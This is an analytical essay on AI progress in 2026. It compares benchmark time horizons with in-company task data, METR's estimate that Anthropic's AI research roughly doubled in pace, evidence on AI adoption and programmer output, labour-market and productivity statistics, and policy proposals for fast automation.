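His claim about growth is weaker. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predict. The calculation above gives a similar result, with a doubling time of about 19 months at 80 percent. But at 50 percent, the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The improvement is also visible without fitting a curve, since agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks of two to four hours in March.

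Naam lists three objections from other people. One is that some of the tasks researchers delegate to agents may be impossible, whereas most of METR's tasks have a human solution. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same calculation would put the 80 percent horizon on the remaining tasks at about 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October, a doubling every six months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, but the slow growth Naam reports depends heavily on it.

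Another objection is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, since Naam estimates benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements. This seems to matter little when he compares the same models. If the usual gap between horizons at 50 and 80 percent success still holds, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week at 50 percent would be about 7 to 10 hours at 80 percent. Naam's ratio of 33 implies 6 to 7 hours.

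The third possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the larger ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model anywhere with work inside two particular companies, but not the ratios of 33 and 41. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody can check how its models do on its own researchers' tasks.

Much of the remaining gap may come from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times professionals who start without background knowledge of the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's software problems to such contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own researchers would take, a task it rates at one hour could take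 METR's professionals five hours or more. Together with a fifth of tasks being impossible, this difference would produce a gap of roughly 13- to 48-fold even if both sets of measurements were correct.

OpenAI's data have other weaknesses. The company's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), says an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long it would take a person. The data exclude tasks with an unclear outcome. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

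The average also combines kinds of work with very different results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed on about 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the systems that run its models. In the September data, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

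Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean a company can expect AI to finish a week's work. Forecasts depend more on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. A constant gap would delay automation without changing the shape of the curve. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmarks by 18 months at METR's pace, or by about two years at the pace of OpenAI's 50 percent horizon.

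## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Benchmark data can't yet show whether AI progress sped up once or is still accelerating. Continued acceleration is more likely if AI is already speeding up AI research. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that it was probably already strong. Google reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own research.

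### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for data analysis. The team worked from records and didn't ask to try the company's unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

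METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

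| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.9 means that between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace. The interval around it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

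METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Evidence from recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. But Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

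*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, had raised the possibility that Anthropic simply used more computing power than the trend implied, in which case progress might later slow again. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

How much of the acceleration is due to AI is less clear. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the staff as a whole did not agree. If 80 percent is right, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast if the contributions are multiplied, or 1.8 times if they are added.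 Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 in their November forecast.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals make the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

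Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR's access revealed details that the company's public statements had obscured. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

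### Faster workers and faster progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. This is compatible with METR's figure of 2, because progress depends on more than people's work.

Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project working and the other five waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the researcher's work 12 times as fast, the project still takes 5.4 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. If half of the improvement in new models comes from research and half from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up, the models improve only 1.4 times as fast. The researcher could start other projects while waiting, but those would compete for the same chips.

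Extra labour helps more if careful thought can replace some experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing power are about equally important and can partly replace each other, so research speed grows with the square root of labour. Twelve times the labour then makes research 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. METR's estimate falls between the results of the two calculations.

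Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses this reasoning in reverse to infer how much AI is helping researchers. If overall progress runs at v times its old pace, and larger training runs still contribute what they did before, software must improve 2v − 1 times as fast as it used to. By the square-root rule, research labour must then be (2v − 1)² times as large.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour needed |
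|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Her own estimate is that doubling overall progress would take 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further advance takes more work. A tenfold gain would be extraordinary, because everything researchers do, including thinking and talking to one another, would have to happen ten times as fast. A company could not achieve that by hiring ten times as many people.

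The table shows how uncertain that inference is. METR's plausible range for the speedup in overall progress, 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to 2.6 to 25 times the labour. In a July note for METR, a researcher guessed that AI research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, far below Cotra's figure of 10. By the square-root rule, 3.5 times the labour nearly doubles the speed of software progress but makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, so the two estimates may partly refer to different kinds of progress.

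The rule may also overstate the speedup. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power is 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research on a given supply of chips, and overall progress would reach at most 1.5 times its old pace. AI could then be responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of overall progress only if it also made experiments more informative or made them require less computing power. METR's central estimate is therefore some evidence against a tight limit from computing power, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments. Overall progress at 1.3 times its old pace would easily be consistent with such a limit.

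### Why it is hard to measure how much AI helps

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The July note for METR suggests this is because AI may write wordier code, and much of the extra code may not have been worth writing before. Coding is also only part of research. If it counted for half, and every line were as useful as before, eight times the code would produce 2.8 times the research under the square-root rule.

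An experiment can avoid some of these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

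The quality of the AI's code was part of the problem. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of these tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

The trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports, because AI tools have improved so much since. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools but reported in February that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may well be the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their recorded times for each task unreliable. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, and METR thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the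 data very weak evidence of how much more.

The remaining evidence is staff surveys, which METR trusts little. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size, question wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. It also treated the October polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

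Some of the disagreement arises because people interpret the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview: the company should be indifferent between keeping AI and having employees who get four hours of work done in every hour without it. A fourfold gain by that standard is very unlikely, according to the post. An engineer who says "four times faster" may only mean that a piece of code took an hour instead of four.

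METR's assessment surprised several people who had followed these figures closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

### Google's different result

Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

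Google's experience shows that AI can take over much of the coding without making the models improve faster. This makes it harder to treat Anthropic's pace as typical of the industry, but it doesn't contradict METR's findings about Anthropic, because the companies may use AI differently and each measures progress on its own index.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Google's progress may have sped up since October. But AI can also be a major source of progress without making progress faster, if it replaces other sources that are declining, as Jones suggests earlier inventions may have done for American growth. Kavukcuoglu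 gave no figure that would distinguish these possibilities, so the October index is better evidence about Google's pace up to October.

Tests of whether AI can do research alone also give reason for caution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, which lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of that method's performance gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

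This is an early result from a single invention, but it agrees with METR's finding that AI still contributes mainly by helping people. It is weaker evidence of how much AI helps, because an assistant that never has a good idea of its own could still double the pace of research by letting people test their ideas much faster.

### Could the acceleration compound?

Cotra thinks the assessment points to much faster progress than most outside researchers have projected. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy.

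The extrapolation starts from METR's two main conclusions, that progress has roughly doubled in speed and that AI is now the main reason. It then assumes that better AI will speed up researchers more and more, and that this will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It also assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, will hold progress back, and that superintelligence is close enough to reach with a year of such progress.

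METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This finding gives some support to the assumption about obstacles, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic removed.

The measured doubling is weak evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating, because the AECI estimate only compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. Suppose the second period brought exactly as much progress as two years at the old pace. The table shows four ways this could have happened and how long each path would take to cover another ten years of old-pace progress. The ten-year figure is only illustrative.

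| Pace since October 2025 | Pace a year later | Old-pace progress in the following year | Time to cover ten more years of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped to a new constant level | 2 | 2 years | 5 years |
| Rose in a straight line | 3 | 4 years | 2 years |
| Rose exponentially | 3.5 | 7 years | 1.2 years |
| Rose along a hyperbola | 4.9 | Infinite | 3 months |

The same measurement is therefore compatible with a wait of three months or five years. METR put the pace in October 2026 at about 2 and considered 3 plausible, which narrows the range a little because it fits the first two rows better than the last two. Anthropic's indicator was already at 1.97 by August, so the published figures show no clear rise between August and October, although the methods differ and two months is a short time.

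None of this rules out a steeper curve later. Even a constant faster pace requires AI to help more and more, as Cotra points out, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research staff and the chips for experiments each double every year, and that this used to be just enough to keep software improving at its old rate. For software to keep improving three times as fast, research effort has to double three times a year, which is an eightfold rise. If chips still only double, the square-root rule requires labour to grow 32-fold:

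√(32 × 2) = 8

Hiring contributes a factor of two, so AI's contribution must grow 16-fold every year just to keep overall progress at twice its previous pace.

Anthropic's reports suggest somewhat slower growth. The company gave a figure of about 4 for Mythos Preview, and staff gave about 12 for the best internal model in October. If the two were six months apart, AI's help was growing ninefold a year. In this example, overall progress would settle at about 1.8 times its old pace. The inputs are rough and self-reported, so the result mainly illustrates that AI's help can grow exponentially without progress continuing to accelerate.

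The curve will keep steepening only if AI's help with research also grows at a rising rate. Once AI does the research, this happens if the returns to research are above one. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic that might help determine whether returns are that high, but Anthropic removed the estimates from the published assessment.

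## Whether faster AI shows up in knowledge work and output

Faster AI raises output only if firms adopt it, people use it for much of their work, and that work produces something customers want. American data now cover each step, and the effect shrinks from one step to the next. A quarter of firms use AI, and programmers who use it write several times as much code, but economy-wide productivity is growing at close to its long-run average rate.

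### Adoption by firms and workers

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they recently used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so an average over six surveys covers the whole sample and removes much of the noise.

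| Twelve weeks ending | Firms using AI | Growth over the previous twelve weeks | Same growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 5.8% | 28% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 9.9% | 50% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 12.1% | 64% |

The growth rate of AI adoption rose during 2026, but over a longer period adoption looks closer to exponential than superexponential. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the Census figure grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, so the latest pace is only a return to the earlier one after a slow winter.

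The longer comparison is rough because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In October 2026, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, but how the wording affected them is unclear.

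Surveys of workers show no acceleration in their use of generative AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share who use it for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. Allen reports about 41 percent from the same survey for November 2025. Use therefore grew by about 20 percent a year both before and after November 2025, though a one-point error in any of these figures would change the comparison.

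Other sources report much higher adoption by firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9 percent of the American businesses in the payments company Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September. The Census survey covers a much broader range of businesses and counts a shop with three employees the same as a large corporation. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census figure is 40.7 percent.

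### How much of the work people do with AI

A firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee occasionally drafts an email with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds of these AI-using firms used it only to help people with tasks and didn't hand any over completely.

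Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, give the most detailed picture. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an AI adoption rate of at least 50 percent among the workers who do them. The highest rate, 61 percent, is for reading documents to gather technical information.

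Even these figures overstate how much work is done with AI, because a worker who uses AI for a task may do most of that task without it. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

Workers who already use AI will probably use it for more tasks even if the number of users levels off. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. They think learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which workers find further uses more easily. This could produce several years of fast growth in AI use, but growth would slow as people ran out of suitable tasks, unless AI became able to do new ones.

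### What programmers produce with AI

Programming is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025. The target was to double output per engineer within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

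The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 percent. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

He and colleagues can confidently attribute only part of the doubling to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used other developers' output in the same months as a benchmark. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, so it might come from better AI models or from something unrelated to AI. They treat the company as a favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Gains were much smaller in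 older code.

The extra code also had to pass review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review replaced much of the missing human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not fall suddenly, but this measure would not capture slower damage to the code.

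A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to finished releases. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

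| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. New iPhone apps increased from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of the app stores studied. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which could be more useful than new phone apps.

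### What this means for models that add up task savings

The fall from 180 to 30 percent is about what one would expect if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as productive while everything else stays the same. Each release then needs

0.36/2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of the work it used to, so the same people can produce 1.3 times as many releases. Acemoglu's method of multiplying a task's share by the saving on it would handle this reasonably well. The mistake would be to apply the gain in commits to all of software development.

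Korinek and colleagues measure the gain per task in logarithms. On that scale, the 2.8-fold effect on commits is 1.03 and the 1.3-fold effect on releases is 0.26. Their starting values, between 0.30 and 0.45, are close to the effect on releases. A model that used the effect on commits for the same share of work would overstate the gain about fourfold.

The example also shows why faster progress in coding need not make output accelerate. Even if writing code took no work, releases could rise by only 56 percent, because the other 64 percent of the work would remain. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This is direct evidence for weak links, although the estimate covers only autocomplete and only software.

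The limit can move, however. Newer agents raise the number of pull requests by more than would be expected from the autocomplete results, apparently because they do more than write code. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewed about 84 percent of pull requests by the end of the study, up from 19 percent. If AI removes the bottlenecks in testing, review and release one after another, gains in finished software could accelerate even if gains in writing code do not.

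### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

In the Census survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it, and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares this with the winter of 2023–24, when 94.6 percent reported no change. Adoption rose a lot between the two surveys, but the share of firms reporting an effect on jobs did not. The answers are imprecise, though. In the earlier survey, slightly more firms reported an effect than used AI.

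Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more business functions were more likely to have cut jobs, so the effect on employment may grow as firms integrate AI more deeply.

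Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall, and wages changed little.

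AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which accounts for problems that affect a whole company. But firms under pressure could still have cut junior programmers before other junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI had almost no effect on either up to 2024, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

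The two results can both be right. If beginners make up 8 percent of an occupation and their number falls by 13 percent, the occupation's total employment falls by only about 1 percent. The Danish data also end earlier, before AI agents were in wide use.

Firms that adopt AI may also grow and hire more people. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured the exposure of workers' tasks to AI across firms from 2010 to 2023. They found that demand for labour was lower in exposed tasks, but firms that adopted AI grew faster, which offset some of the losses. Most of these data predate generative AI, which may replace a wider range of tasks.

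All these comparisons depend on knowing which occupations use AI. Common exposure scores explain only 5 to 53 percent of the differences in actual use between occupations, according to Bick and colleagues. For example, 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent. Chat logs are also hard to match to occupations. In one dataset, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations count as editing documents, but official descriptions list that task only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers.

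Bick and colleagues cite the work of Brynjolfsson and several others as using chat logs in this way. If the errors in predicted use are random, they make real effects look smaller, so a finding of no effect is weaker evidence than it seems. Errors concentrated in clerical work, where predicted use is often too high, could bias the results in either direction.

### National output and productivity

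American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI contributed to this growth mainly through investment. In the first estimate, investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

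This spending is weak evidence about whether AI makes people more productive. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. Imports also offset much of the direct effect. If a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports because the chips were not made in America. In the third quarter, AI-related investment and imports made contributions of about equal size, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

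Productivity, or output per hour, is a better measure. In American nonfarm businesses, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But a single quarter is a poor guide, and growth over the full year was 2.4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) compares several longer periods.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
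|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak 2010s to about its long-run average. Some of the recovery came before most firms used generative AI. Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, including computers, and total factor productivity would better separate that effect from other gains.

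Two figures in the same release could be early signs of a larger effect from AI. Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year. These companies make up much of the business sector, so the gap between 5.0 and 2.4 percent may be partly a measurement problem. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would reduce this share, but it had already been falling for much of this century.

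### Why the totals cannot yet separate the forecasts

AI's contribution to economic growth is still small, and at this stage different growth paths look alike. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth today and 0.2 points a year from now. The table extends these illustrative numbers along three paths.

| Years from now | Same increase every year | Doubles every year | Each doubling 20% shorter |
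|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15 |

After two years the paths differ by at most 0.2 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of productivity growth over the latest year by more than that, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. Quarterly GDP growth varies much more. It rose from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent one quarter later (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

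The same is true of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which diverge mostly after 2027. In the year to mid-2027, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points more to productivity growth in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. That is as large as the difference between average productivity growth in the 2010s and since 2019. A difference of this size is clear in averages over many years but easy to miss in a single year.

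Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is weak evidence for gradual automation, because someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s would also predict it. It does count against forecasts that AI would have transformed the economy by now. One strong quarter of productivity growth is also weak evidence for explosive growth.

### Which indicators would diverge first

Scenarios of AI progress should differ in the depth of AI use well before they differ in GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the frequency with which people use AI on the tasks it affects rises in the year to mid-2027 by about 23 percent in the modest scenario, 56 percent in the substantial one and 89 percent in the extreme one.

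Current adoption data support different scenarios. The number of workers using AI is growing by about 20 percent a year, close to the modest scenario, while the number of firms using it recently grew at an annual rate of 64 percent, slightly faster than in the substantial scenario. Neither figure measures how much each worker or firm uses AI, so repeated surveys of individual tasks, like those of Bick and colleagues, would be more useful. If AI use is about to surge, the share of tasks for which most people use AI should soon rise well above 3 percent.

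A sudden jump in AI adoption would probably show up first in firms' plans. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 percent expected to be using it six months later, and about 21 or 22 percent were using it that summer.

The next indicator is how much of the gain in tasks reaches finished products. In Demirer and colleagues' study, releases rose only about a quarter as much as commits, measured in logarithms. If that ratio rose with newer AI tools, bottlenecks would be easing. Similar measures for legal work or accounting would show whether the change extended beyond software. If the ratio stayed the same while coding sped up, that would support the view that human review and judgment limit output.

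Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI may also fall early, because firms can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. This decline is harder to interpret, since hiring also falls in ordinary downturns. It would be stronger evidence of AI's effect if it were largest where workers actually use AI most and continued while the rest of the economy grew.

Productivity should rise in individual industries before the national figure rises noticeably. In information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms already use AI. If these industries supplied a fifth of output and their productivity growth rose by 3 percentage points, the national rate would rise by only about 0.6 points. The change would be much easier to see in the industry data, although the output of services such as legal advice is hard to measure.

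## Policies proposed to prepare for fast automation

National statistics can't yet show how fast AI will change knowledge work, so most proposals match different policies to different speeds of change. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine groups of policy ideas, mostly from outside economists, by the speed of change they suit. In June 2026, Anthropic published its own Economic Policy Framework for the United States, which uses unemployment as the main guide. The highest of its three unemployment levels is 25 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has a Concept of a Plan*.

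| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with more people losing and changing jobs | Training grants, wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for keeping workers, investment accounts |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid to the hardest-hit industries, basic payments, possible limits on the pace of job replacement |
| About 25% | Lasting income support and redistribution |

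Almost none of the measures aimed at AI's effect on jobs is law yet. The federal government has created investment accounts and makes the first deposit when a child is born, but these accounts are not specific to AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but those laws deal with safety. President Trump has talked about "giving back something to the public", according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, but that remark is not a bill. Many of the detailed proposals come from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in what governments choose.

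### Retraining, wage insurance and help with changing jobs

If automation is gradual, most people who lose a job can find another, and policy can help them do it sooner. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass propose paying employers about $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position, funded from existing subsidies for higher education. According to Anthropic's framework, the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. Shorter programmes tied to particular employers have raised incomes more. They should also be safer if AI advances quickly, because trainees start work within months, which leaves less time for the job to disappear first.

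Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research centre, thinks the American tax code favours spending on AI over spending on training. A company can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but faces limits on deducting training costs. She would allow immediate deductions for all job-related training and remove the $5,250 cap on tax-free educational assistance. Anthropic proposes tax credits for firms that adopt AI and move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. Such credits can keep unproductive firms in business and encourage fraud. Amodei thinks governments should accept these inefficiencies because productivity gains from AI will probably outweigh them.

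Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take one that pays less. If an $80,000 worker accepts a $60,000 job and the insurance covers half the difference, the worker gets $10,000 a year for a limited time. The payment makes it easier to take a new job early and start building a career there. Hyman and colleagues (2024), whom Anthropic cites, found that American wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

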